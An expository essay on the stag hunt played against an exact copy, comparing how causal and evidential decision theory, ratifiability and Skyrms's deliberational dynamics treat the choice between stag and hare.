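# The stag hunt against an exact copy in causal and evidential decision theory

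## The stag hunt, the exact copy and the two rules of choice

The stag hunt is a game in which two players each choose between a large prize that they can win only if both pursue it and a smaller prize that either can secure alone. Game theorists use it to study trust and coordination. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires, consider a stranger version in which her partner is an exact copy who will reason as she does and make the same choice.

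Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) treat such a partner differently. Under CDT, a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected consequences, and her act has no effect on what the copy does. Under EDT, she chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on her performing it, and her act is excellent evidence of what the copy does. Philosophers have mostly explored this disagreement through other cases, especially Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt differs from both in a way that creates a problem for each theory.

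### The worked game

The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A band of early hunters is stalking a deer, and the hunt can succeed only if each man stays at his post. A hare runs past one of them. Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it. In a sentence quoted in a John Templeton Foundation feature on stag hunts, Rousseau says the man would care very little that he had made his companions lose the deer. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a boat, who get somewhere if both row, while a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

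Rousseau did not say how much a hare is worth compared with a share of a deer. In Skyrms's version, a hunter gets 3 for hunting hare whatever her partner does, and for hunting stag she gets 4 if her partner also hunts stag and 0 if he does not. In each cell of the matrix, the first number is the payoff of the hunter who chooses the row, and the second is her partner's.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
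|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The numbers are utilities: they measure how much a hunter values an outcome, and each hunter cares only about her own.

The standard tool for analysing such a matrix is the Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy maximises his payoff if the strategies of the others stay fixed. To find the equilibria of the stag hunt, take the cells in turn. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switched to hare would drop from 4 to 3, so neither has a reason to switch. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switched to stag would drop from 3 to 0, so again neither has a reason to switch. In the two remaining cells one hunter is out alone after the stag and would gain 3 by switching to hare. The game therefore has two equilibria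 in pure acts, that is, acts chosen outright and not by a lottery. (Nash also let players randomise, which adds a third equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4.)

A hunter's better act depends on what she expects her partner to do. Let p be her credence, or degree of belief, that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p, and hunting hare has a payoff of 3. The two are equal at p = 3/4, so she should hunt stag if p is higher than that and hare if it is lower. For example, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3.2 if she is 80 per cent confident that her partner will do the same, but only 2.8 if she is 70 per cent confident.

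Game theorists have two criteria for ranking the equilibria of such a game, and here they select different ones. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare, so stag is payoff-dominant. Risk dominance concerns safety. In a symmetric game with two players and two acts, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose act is the better reply to a partner equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hunting hare 3, so hare is risk-dominant. An equivalent test multiplies the amounts the two players would each lose by departing alone from an equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for hare and 1 × 1 = 1 for stag.

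van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, study a general form of the game in which the safe act pays x and the risky one pays 1 or 0. Dividing the payoffs above by 4 gives their game with x = 3/4. The safe act is risk-dominant whenever x exceeds 1/2, so hare would keep that status even if it paid only slightly more than 2.

Many game theorists regard the payoff-dominant equilibrium as the natural one. One argument for it, which borrows from Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining, is that the players know they would agree to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the pair reasons as a unit, when the task was to explain what each individual has reason to do. They also doubt the intuition behind the argument. Suppose a bet pays you $10,000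 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. The outcome in which both accept is payoff-dominant, but accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even after discussing it with the stranger. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the theory of risk dominance in 1988, ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they recognised that the justification was questionable. Harsanyi later ranked risk dominance first.

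### What makes a partner an exact copy

In this version, the other hunter is an exact copy of the agent, with the same decision procedure and the same inputs. They have the same evidence, payoffs and surroundings, including every detail that could affect the choice. Neither hunter's choice causally influences the other's, and both hunters know all this. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, describes such a pair for a different game. They are perfect duplicates in duplicate environments, in a deterministic universe, and both are certain of this.

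If the procedure is deterministic, two hunters who run it on the same inputs choose the same act, so only two cells of the matrix can occur, and the hunters get either 4 each or 3 each. Neither hunter's choice influences the other's. Similarly, two calculators of the same make show the same answer when given the same sum, although neither display affects the other.

An agent who knows that her copy will match her still does not know, before she decides, which act they will both perform. With an ordinary partner, p reflects what she has learned about him, such as his reliability or his taste for hare. With a deterministic exact copy, her credence that the copy will hunt stag must equal her credence that she will hunt stag herself, so the p she uses to judge whether stag is worth the risk is also a forecast of her own decision.

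If her partner is merely similar to her, all four cells of the matrix are possible again, and one hunter may be left with nothing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, considers a partner who is 80 per cent likely to choose as you do, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an opponent who does so 90 per cent of the time.

A partner who is rational but not an exact copy may also choose differently from the agent. In *Ah, sh, push it!*, a discussion of a puzzle by the philosopher Reed Richter, Schwarz distinguishes an "atom-for-atom copy" from a partner about whom the agent knows only that he is ideally rational. The difference is large in the stag hunt, because hunting stag is the best choice for someone confident enough that the partner will do the same, and hunting hare is best for someone who is not. Two perfectly rational hunters with different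 expectations can therefore make different choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of two friends who want to meet, cannot communicate, and must each pick one of two parties. Even if both are rational and know that the other is, they may end up at different parties.

The textbook's argument against splitting credence evenly carries over to the stag hunt. Suppose a hunter knows only that her partner is rational, and she gives even odds to his hunting stag or hare. If those odds were right for her, they would be right for him too, since he is in the same position. But a rational hunter with even odds hunts hare, so she should be nearly certain that he will hunt hare, which contradicts her even odds. The even split that defines risk dominance is therefore hard to defend as the credence of a player who has thought the game through, though it may still have merit as a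 test of how much uncertainty an equilibrium can withstand.

### Two rules for calculating the value of an act

CDT and EDT both assign each act an average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability, and both recommend the act with the highest average. They differ in the weights. Let S stand for a possible state of the world (in the worked game, what the partner does), let u(A, S) be the payoff of act A in that state, and let Cr be the agent's credence. The two formulas are

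U(A) = Σ Cr(S) × u(A, S)

V(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A, S)

with each sum running over all the states. U is causal expected utility. It uses the agent's unconditional credence in each state. V, the evidential counterpart, uses her credence in the state conditional on her performing the act. The letters go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals.

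The formula for U applies only if the agent's acts have no causal influence on the states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates why with a student who notices that she will have more fun without studying if she is going to pass her exam, and also if she is going to fail. She concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed, although studying makes it more likely. A causal theorist can avoid the mistake by describing the states differently, or by replacing Cr(S) with the probability that S would obtain if the agent performed the act, as Robert Stalnaker proposed. The theorist needs neither change when the copy is causally isolated from the agent, because on the usual causal reading, what the copy would do if the agent hunted stag is what the copy is going to do anyway.

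For the worked game, this gives U(stag) = 4p and U(hare) = 3. The evidential formula gives V(hare) = 3 and V(stag) = 4r, where r is the probability that the copy hunts stag given that the agent does. For a deterministic exact copy, r is 1 whatever the value of p, provided the agent has nonzero credence that it will hunt stag. V(stag) is then 4, which is higher than V(hare), but the assumptions behind this result need a closer look.

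The standard example of a case where the formulas give different recommendations is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The night before, a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would take both. If the agent is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is correct, V is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 for taking one box and 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends one box. If q is the agent's credence that the million is there, U is 1,000,000q for one box and 1,000,000q + 1,000 for both, so CDT recommends both whatever the value of q.

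An exact copy resembles a predictor who cannot be wrong. Some theorists think that such a predictor makes taking one box clearly right in Newcomb's problem, because the choice is then between a sure million and a sure thousand. Causal theorists disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Howard Sobel's argument that certainty about the prediction does not change the problem, because the agent who takes one box and gets the million would still have got £1,000 more by taking both. If Sobel is right, a causal reasoner cannot resolve the stag hunt's difficulties just by pointing out that the copy is perfect.

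### Why this is not the prisoner's dilemma again

The best-known game against a copy is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners who both confess get five years each, and two who both stay silent get one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets eight. Confessing therefore saves a prisoner three years if his partner confesses and one year if his partner is silent. An act that pays more than another whatever the other player does dominates it, and Nash observed that no equilibrium can contain a dominated strategy. Mutual silence, good as it is for the pair, is thus not an equilibrium. (Dominance in this sense compares acts; payoff dominance and risk dominance compare equilibria.)

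Gibbard and Harper, and separately David Lewis, saw that the prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin is a Newcomb problem for each prisoner, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. If the partner is 80 per cent likely to match, V is −2.4 for silence and −4 for confessing, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing at any credence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reports that many decision theorists accept confessing even against a perfect copy, but argues that an agent does better to cooperate when its opponent is guaranteed to act identically.

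In the stag hunt, neither act dominates the other. Stag is better by 1 if the copy hunts stag, and hare is better by 3 if the copy hunts hare. Causal theorists sometimes defend taking both of Newcomb's boxes by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque one. She would advise taking both whatever she saw, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. In the stag hunt, a friend who had seen what the copy was about to do would advise stag if the copy was about to hunt stag and hare if it was about to hunt hare, so an agent who had not heard her advice could not work out what it was. Skyrms draws a related contrast for ordinary players between the prisoner's dilemma, where individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit, and the stag hunt, where mutual benefit conflicts with personal risk and the rational choice depends on what one believes about the other player.

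A causal reasoner can ignore p in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt, where she needs to know whether p is above 3/4. With an exact copy, p is her credence about what she herself will do. She also knows that the pair will end with 4 each or 3 each. It is an open question whether that knowledge settles her choice or whether she can rationally hunt either animal, because each act can be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once she has decided on it. The evidential reasoner seems to have an easier choice, between a certain 4 and a certain 3. But the 4 depends on treating her own act as evidence of what the copy will do, and whether evidential reasoning alone leads her to hunt stag is not yet settled.

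## Why a causal reasoner can rationally choose either stag or hare

Since U(stag) = 4p and U(hare) = 3, a hunter who follows CDT needs to know whether p, her credence that her partner will hunt stag, is above 3/4. She could try to find out more about an ordinary partner, but any evidence about an exact copy's choice is also evidence about her own, which she has not made yet.

Some causal theorists conclude that she may rationally hunt either animal. Their case depends on the claims that nothing in the description of the game fixes p and that both acts are ratifiable, so whichever she decides on will still look best to her once she has decided.

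### Why the copy leaves p open

Because the agent knows that the copy will match her, her credence about the copy's choice must equal her credence about her own. But this allows any value of p from 0 to 1.

Under CDT, an agent with a p of 0.9 should hunt stag and an agent with a p of 0.5 should hunt hare, even if both correctly believe that they are playing against their own exact copies. To fault either agent, a critic would have to show that her credence about what she herself will do is wrong. The only evidence the worked game includes about this is the payoffs and the fact that the partner is a copy.

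She might try to work out p from the assumption that she is rational. Whether this helps depends on which acts are ratifiable.

### Jeffrey's idea and Harper's definition

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The first edition, from 1965, had set out a theory of choice that used no causal concepts. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), examples like Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the one to choose, and he wanted to handle them within his own framework.

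Jeffrey suggested that an agent evaluate each act using the beliefs she would have if she had finally decided on it. The act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected value given those beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who had decided to take only the opaque box would be confident that it held the million, and one who had decided to take both boxes would be confident that it was empty. In either case, she would expect to get £1,000 more by taking both than by taking only the opaque box, so only taking both is ratifiable.

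Skyrms objects that Jeffrey never defined the idea precisely within his framework. Jeffrey himself reported a problem that Bas van Fraassen raised using a prisoner's dilemma with a clone. If the agent might fail to carry out her decision, then even after she decides, her act can remain evidence of what the clone does, and the evidential reasoning Jeffrey wanted to block can return.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives a definition that avoids this difficulty by comparing the acts causally. Let U_X(Y) be the causal expected utility of act Y on the supposition that the agent has decided on X:

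U_X(Y) = Σ Cr(S | X) × u(Y, S)

Then X is ratifiable if and only if

U_X(X) ≥ U_X(Y) for every available act Y.

The formula combines two kinds of supposition. To get the weights, the agent treats X as evidence and asks what the copy is probably doing if she does X. She then holds those weights fixed while calculating the expected payoff of X and of each alternative. Harper points out that game theorists also reason in both ways. They first infer what the other player will do from what the agent does, then ask whether the agent could gain by acting differently while the other player's act stays the same.

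Skyrms adopts an equivalent definition and observes that U_X(X) equals V(X), the evidential value of X, because both use the agent's credences conditional on X. But the test compares V(X) with U_X(Y), which values Y using those same credences, rather than with V(Y). Causal and evidential decision theory can therefore assign a decision the same value and still disagree about whether to make it.

### Running the test on stag and hare

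Suppose the agent has decided on stag. Her partner is an exact copy, so she is certain that the copy will hunt stag too. With that belief fixed, hunting stag gives her U_stag(stag) = 4 and switching to hare would give her U_stag(hare) = 3, so stag is ratifiable.

Now suppose she has decided on hare. She is certain that the copy will hunt hare, so switching to stag would leave her hunting the stag alone. U_hare(hare) = 3 is greater than U_hare(stag) = 0, so hare is ratifiable as well.

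Before she decides, she needs some credence, however small, in each act, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. The test also uses the payoffs of outcomes that can't occur with a deterministic exact copy, such as the 0 for hunting stag while the copy hunts hare. Harper defends using these payoffs by arguing that the agent's certainty that the two will match does not make the copy's act causally dependent on hers.

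Neither result requires a perfect copy. Stag is ratifiable as long as r, the probability that the partner hunts stag if the agent does, is at least 3/4. Hare is ratifiable as long as the probability that the partner hunts stag if the agent hunts hare is at most 3/4. If the partner is 80 per cent likely to match the agent whatever she does, both acts are ratifiable. On the supposition that she hunts stag, stag has an expected payoff of 3.2 and hare has 3. On the supposition that she hunts hare, stag has an expected payoff of only 0.8 and hare still has 3. If the partner is only 70 per cent likely to match her, stag's expected payoff is 2.8 on the supposition that she hunts it, so only hare is ratifiable. Hare remains ratifiable as long as the partner is at least 25 per cent likely to match her.

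The two ratifiable acts correspond to the game's two pure Nash equilibria. An act is ratifiable if a player who has decided on it would not gain by departing from it alone, given what her decision indicates about the other player. Skyrms describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. The economist Robert Aumann independently reached the same idea in 1987, while studying what players can conclude from common knowledge of one another's rationality.

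Skyrms also proves a result about agents who know that they are rational. Suppose an agent is about to learn something, perhaps only by thinking, and knows that she will then choose an act with the highest expected utility. Suppose she also knows which act she would choose after each thing she might learn. Then she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so she must be certain from the start that she will take both and that the opaque box is empty.

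In the stag hunt, the result is much less informative. She can be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act, but every act available to her is ratifiable. If she expects to learn nothing before she chooses, the assumptions restrict p further. If p is above 3/4, stag is the only best act, so she must be certain that she will hunt it, and p must be 1. By the same reasoning, if p is below 3/4, it must be 0. It can also be exactly 3/4, provided that she does not know how she will break the tie. Knowing that she is rational may therefore rule out most values of p, but she can still be certain that she will hunt stag or certain that she will hunt hare.

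### Problems with one, two or no ratifiable acts

Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma with a twin each have exactly one ratifiable act. The essay *Can you control the past?* presents the second problem with two deterministic software twins that receive exactly the same inputs. With the prison terms used earlier, a prisoner who supposes he will stay silent expects one year if he does and none if he confesses, so silence is not ratifiable. If he supposes he will confess, he expects five years if he does and eight if he stays silent, so confessing is ratifiable.

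Death in Damascus, a problem due to Gibbard and Harper, has no ratifiable pure act. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from very reliable predictions, and the man will die if he is in the city listed there. Whichever city he decides on, he becomes confident that the book lists it, and he would do better to choose the other.

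In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, by contrast, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges to reward her if the prediction is correct. Act 1 pays 1 if the demon has predicted it, Act 2 pays 2 if the demon has predicted it, and an act the demon has not predicted pays nothing. The agent is certain that the prediction is correct. So on the supposition that she chooses Act 1, Act 1 beats Act 2 by 1 to 0, and on the supposition that she chooses Act 2, Act 2 beats Act 1 by 2 to 0. Skyrms remarks that she is in effect playing a pure coordination game with the demon.

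| Problem | Which pure acts pass | Number of ratifiable pure acts |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Taking both boxes | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Confessing | 1 |
| Death in Damascus | Neither city | 0 |
| Nice Demon | Act 1 and Act 2 | 2 |
| Stag hunt with an exact copy | Stag and hare | 2 |

The stag hunt and the Nice Demon each have two ratifiable acts, but they differ in how much confidence the better act requires. In the Nice Demon, Act 2 has the higher causal expected utility when the agent's credence that the demon predicted it exceeds 1/3, so an agent with even odds should choose it. In the stag hunt, an agent with even odds should choose hare. Because Act 2 is both the better-paying act and the safer one, it can easily seem the only sensible choice. Weirich (1986) holds in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* that both acts are ratifiable but only the one that pays 2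 is rational, though he grants that intuitions about such cases are controversial. His verdict is harder to carry over to the stag hunt, where the act that pays more is also the riskier one.

Skyrms uses the Nice Demon to argue against the more ambitious hope that ratifiability makes causal and evidential decision theory agree at the moment of action. Suppose the agent starts 90 per cent confident that she will choose Act 1. While she is undecided, the evidential values are 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, but if she settles on Act 1, the causal values are 1 and 0. Skyrms proves that no coherent model of deliberation in which the relevant conditional probabilities change continuously can make the theories agree from every starting point. His proof would work equally well with the worked game, where V(stag) stays at 4 and V(hare) at 3 however the agent leans, but U(stag) falls to 0 if she settles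 on hare. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that critics consider such attempts at reconciliation failures, though Simon Huttegger has more recently developed a version of deliberative decision theory that reconciles the two theories' recommendations.

Other critics object to treating ratifiability as a requirement. *Back to ratificationism?* objects that a rule of maximising expected utility among ratifiable acts gives no recommendation in problems like Death in Damascus, where the agent has no ratifiable acts. Schwarz wants decision theory to supply instructions for building an ideal agent, and he doesn't think these should fail to cover a case whenever it has no ratifiable act. Harper regards such cases as pathological and is content for CDT to make no recommendation in them.

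Requiring ratifiability can also lead to a poor choice when a ratifiable act exists. In an example from Skyrms, the agent picks one of three shells after an excellent predictor has placed money under them. If the predictor foresaw shell 1, there are 10 cents under shell 1 and nothing under the others. If the predictor foresaw shell 2, there is $10 under shell 2 and $100 under shell 3. If the predictor foresaw shell 3, there is $20 under shell 3 and $200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, because an agent who decided on shell 2 would then prefer shell 3, and vice versa. But shell 1 pays at most 10 cents, and shell 2 or shell 3 has a higher expected utility unless the agent is more than 99.86 per cent confident that the predictor foresaw shell 1.

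Neither problem arises in the stag hunt, because whatever the agent's p, the act with the highest causal expected utility is ratifiable. For the same reason, the ratifiability requirement does not narrow her options. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest unconditional causal utility. In the worked game, which act that is depends on p, the credence she was trying to settle.

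### A mixture that passes and why it is unstable

The deterministic copy has only the two pure acts, stag and hare. Suppose instead that each hunter can use a spinner that selects stag with probability x and hare otherwise. The copy sets the same x as the agent, but the spinners land independently, so one hunter can hunt stag while the other hunts hare. Harper likewise assumes that a partner who does what the agent does will choose the same mixture, but that no one can predict how a spinner will land.

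On the supposition that the agent has settled on x, the copy hunts stag with probability x. If she then used a spinner set to y instead, her expected payoff would be

4xy + 3(1 − y).

At x = 3/4 this is 3y + 3 − 3y, which is 3 for every y. No alternative beats the mixture, so it is ratifiable. It corresponds to the third Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. At any other x strictly between 0 and 1, one of the pure acts does better than the mixture, so no other independent mixture is ratifiable.

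The 3/4 mixture has little to recommend it. Both hunters choose stag with probability 9/16, both choose hare with probability 1/16, and they choose differently with probability 6/16. The agent's expected payoff is 3, which she could get for certain by hunting hare, and she has a 3/16 chance of getting nothing.

The mixture is also unstable. If she moves the setting from 75 to 76 per cent, and the copy does the same, the expected payoff of pure stag rises to 3.04 and she has a reason to raise the setting further. At 74 per cent it falls to 2.96 and she has a reason to switch to hare. In Death in Damascus, the corresponding mixture gives each city an even chance, and a man who leans towards either city has a reason to choose the other, which brings him back towards the mixture. Harper can therefore recommend it to him as the best he can do, whereas a hunter at 3/4 has no reason to return there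 after even a small change.

The result changes if the two spinners always land alike, for instance because both run the same program from the same starting number. The agent then expects 4 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4, for an average of 3.75. She would do worse by ignoring her spinner and choosing either pure act. But the spinners now serve as a shared signal for which pure act both hunters perform, an arrangement Aumann called a correlated equilibrium.

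The hunter therefore has a ratifiable choice even without mixtures. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, also warns against trying to solve a decision problem by adding options to it and then solving the new problem.

### The view that either act is rational

If the agent has two ratifiable acts and nothing fixes p, a causal theorist can say that she may choose either. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, lists this as one of four positions that causal theorists hold on problems with the structure of the Nice Demon. He attributes it to Jack Spencer and to Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Two of the other positions add a rule that selects one act by comparing payoffs. The fourth, James Joyce's, makes the right choice depend on how likely the agent thinks each act is when she starts to deliberate. Weatherson does not take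 sides. He concludes that CDT is now a family of theories that agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about cases like this one.

The permissive view is appealing because an agent can defend either choice. Suppose she hunted hare and a critic says she should have hunted stag. The copy hunted hare, as she had confidently expected, so she would have got nothing by hunting stag. The critic also can't show that she should have expected stag from both of them, because the payoffs and the copying are equally consistent with either expectation. An agent who hunted stag can similarly answer a critic who says she should have chosen the safer option of hare.

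Skyrms gives a general reason to think that neither agent has made a mistake by causal standards. If an agent chooses a ratifiable act and then updates her beliefs on the fact that she does it, the act has the highest causal expected utility by the time she performs it. He extends the result to more complicated deliberation, provided the act remains ratifiable up to the moment of choice. Both acts in the worked game meet that condition because she remains certain while she deliberates that the copy will match her.

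The obvious objection is that the hare hunter gets 3 when she could foresee that stag hunters get 4. A causal theorist will reply that she could not have got the extra 1, given what the copy did. She gives the same reply to the similar objection about confessing in the prisoner's dilemma. But the objection is stronger here, because she can endorse stag without giving up any of her causal theory, whereas she can't endorse silence, which is dominated. To endorse stag, she needs only a further rule for choosing between ratifiable acts. The permissive view therefore has to maintain that rationality requires no such rule, and Weirich, for one, thinks it does require one.

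Weatherson's paper bears on a more general form of the complaint, that a theory must be mistaken if its followers foreseeably end up poorer. He describes a game in which the agent sees how a coin has landed and then says "Up" or "Down" in front of a demon who has predicted her strategy and wants to guess the coin. An evidential agent says "Up" for heads and "Down" for tails. Each choice looks best when she makes it, but this strategy reveals the coin to the demon, and she averages 42. An agent who follows one of the causal theories that compare payoffs says "Up" either way, which tells the demon nothing about the coin, and she averages 127. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently argue from average returns to the truth of their theory.

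That weakens the inference from "hare hunters do worse" to "hare hunters are irrational". But it gives no positive reason to hunt hare, and the worked game has no later stage in which hare hunters might catch up. The permissive view has to rest on the claim that each act is the best response to what the agent will believe when she performs it.

### The objection from decision dependence

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) discuss what a person "subjectively ought" to do, which depends on how she believes the world to be. A hungry guest who has no idea that the hors d'oeuvres contain botulism subjectively ought to eat them, even though doing so will be disastrous. Hare and Hedden examine theories on which what someone subjectively ought to do at a given time sometimes depends on what she believes she will do at that time, a claim they call Decision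 Dependence.

If CDT tells an agent to maximise expected utility by her current credences, it implies Decision Dependence in the worked game. An agent who is 80 per cent confident that she will hunt stag ought to hunt stag, and one who is only 70 per cent confident of this ought to hunt hare. In Hare and Hedden's terms, the decision is self-reinforcing, because becoming more confident in either act makes that act look better, whereas Death in Damascus is self-frustrating.

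A natural objection is that this gets the relation between advice and prediction backwards. The agent consults a decision theory to settle what she will do, so a theory whose advice depends on what she expects to do seems to need the answer in advance. Pessimism also seems to justify itself. Suppose the agent with a credence of 70 per cent has no evidence that the other agent lacks, and is simply a little less sure of herself. She ought to hunt hare, and her copy, which is equally unsure, will hunt hare too. Each loses a unit of utility, and hare was the right choice only because she doubted that she would choose stag.

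Armendt defends CDT with the principle that an agent should base a rational choice on all of her relevant beliefs at the time she makes it. If her beliefs about her own act are evidence about something that affects the outcome, she would be wrong to leave them out.

Armendt develops the reply using an example by Andy Egan. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Hitting him would be worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and initially thinks that she won't shoot, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. With her initial beliefs, shooting has the higher causal expected utility. Egan takes this to be a counterexample to CDT, since shooting is plainly a bad idea. Armendt answers that Egan has applied CDT's recommendation for Mary's initial beliefs to a later time, when her beliefs have changed. Once she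 finds herself inclined to shoot, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and CDT then recommends that she refrain.

The reply works less well for the stag hunt. As Mary leans towards an act, her beliefs shift against it, so a bad initial recommendation does not last. But a hunter who leans towards hare becomes more confident that both she and the copy will hunt hare, which strengthens the recommendation to hunt hare. Armendt's principle can show that she is right to use the credence she has, but it gives her no reason to have started with a different one.

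Fusco also accepts decision dependence, and explains how it arises from ordinary principles for revising beliefs. When an agent learns what the prizes are, she can rationally change her credence about which act she will perform. If her act is correlated with some independent state of the world, that change also affects her credence about the state, and so the causal expected utilities. Fusco describes this as a modest exception to the Humean view that our beliefs do not depend on our values. On this account, the theory of choice works as usual. A hunter with a copy uses p just as a hunter with an ordinary partner uncontroversially does, though her p is also a credence about her own act.

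A critic can fairly reply that this difference matters. The hunter has to take an ordinary partner's habits as given, but when she makes up her own mind, she also changes her evidence about the copy. This reply helps the permissive view at least as much as its opponents, because if p is hers to settle, she does not have to treat her first guess about herself as a constraint.

The permissive view can avoid Decision Dependence if it counts an act as permissible whenever it is ratifiable. The test for stag uses the probability that the copy hunts stag given that the agent does, and the test for hare uses the probability that the copy hunts hare given that the agent does. Neither probability changes as she becomes more or less confident about which act she will choose. An agent with a p of 0.9 and one with a p of 0.2 therefore have the same two permissible acts. The first may still decide on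 hare, because by the time she acts she will no longer expect the copy to hunt stag. The drawback is that the view doesn't help an undecided agent choose.

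## Letting deliberation decide between stag and hare

A hunter who learns only that she may hunt either animal still has to pick one. Some causal theorists think she can make progress by continuing to deliberate. When she works out which act looks better, she learns something about which act she is likely to choose and, because her partner is an exact copy, about what it will do. She should then recalculate using that information.

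Suppose she starts with p = 1/2. Hare then looks better, so she becomes more confident that she and the copy will both hunt hare, which makes hare look better still. If she continues until her credences stop changing, she will settle on hare. Critics object to CDT because its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do, and this proposal uses that dependence to reach a verdict.

### Skyrms's model

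Skyrms develops the idea in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), and Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, sets out the model and criticises it. An agent's state of indecision consists of a probability for each act she is considering. In the worked game, these are p for stag and 1 − p for hare. The utility of the status quo is the expected utility of a mixed act with those probabilities:

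U(status quo) = p × 4p + (1 − p) × 3 = 4p² − 3p + 3

At p = 1/2 this is 2.5. Harper reads the mixed act as the best estimate of what the agent would do if she had to choose immediately. A deterministic hunter can't randomize, so for her p can only be an estimate of which pure act she would perform. The 2.5 is a benchmark for comparing the two acts while she holds fixed her credence about the copy. It isn't a forecast of her payoff, since she knows that the copies will get either 4 each or 3 each.

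After each calculation, she revises her state of indecision. Skyrms requires her revision rule to "seek the good". The rule may raise the probability of an act only if the act has a higher utility than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts. With only two acts, p must therefore rise if it is between 3/4 and 1 and fall if it is between 0 and 3/4.

One rule that meets the conditions is the Darwin rule, which Skyrms took from John Maynard Smith's work on evolutionary games:

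P_next(X) = P(X) × U(X) / U(status quo)

If p starts at 0.50, the new credence in stag is 0.50 × 2 / 2.5 = 0.40. Stag now has a utility of 1.6 and the status quo has a utility of 2.44, so the next credence is 0.40 × 1.6 / 2.44, or about 0.26. The table gives the first five rounds from four starting points.

| Round | Start at 0.50 | Start at 0.74 | Start at 0.75 | Start at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
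| 0 | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.734 | 0.750 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.730 | 0.750 | 0.835 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.849 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.864 |

The hunter who starts at 0.50 is practically certain of hare after five rounds, while the one who starts at 0.80 needs eleven rounds to get above 0.95. Stag can be better than hare by at most 1, but hare can be better than stag by as much as 3, so the pull towards hare can be much stronger.

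Deliberation stops where P_next equals p, at what Skyrms calls a deliberational equilibrium. This happens at p = 0, p = 3/4 and p = 1, which match the three Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. The equilibrium at 3/4 is unstable. When a hunter is slightly away from it, each round increases her distance from it by about a quarter, so a start at 0.74 eventually leads to hare and a start at 0.76 to stag.

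The exact numbers are partly arbitrary, because the Darwin rule needs non-negative utilities and its speed depends on where the zero of the scale is. If every payoff were higher by 1, the first step from 0.50 would take the hunter to 0.43 instead of 0.40, even though her preferences would be the same. The end point of deliberation is more robust. Skyrms proves that, given continuous feedback, an equilibrium for one rule that seeks the good is also an equilibrium for every other such rule. Every such rule also moves p away from 3/4, so none that changes p continuously can take a hunter from one side of 3/4 to the other.

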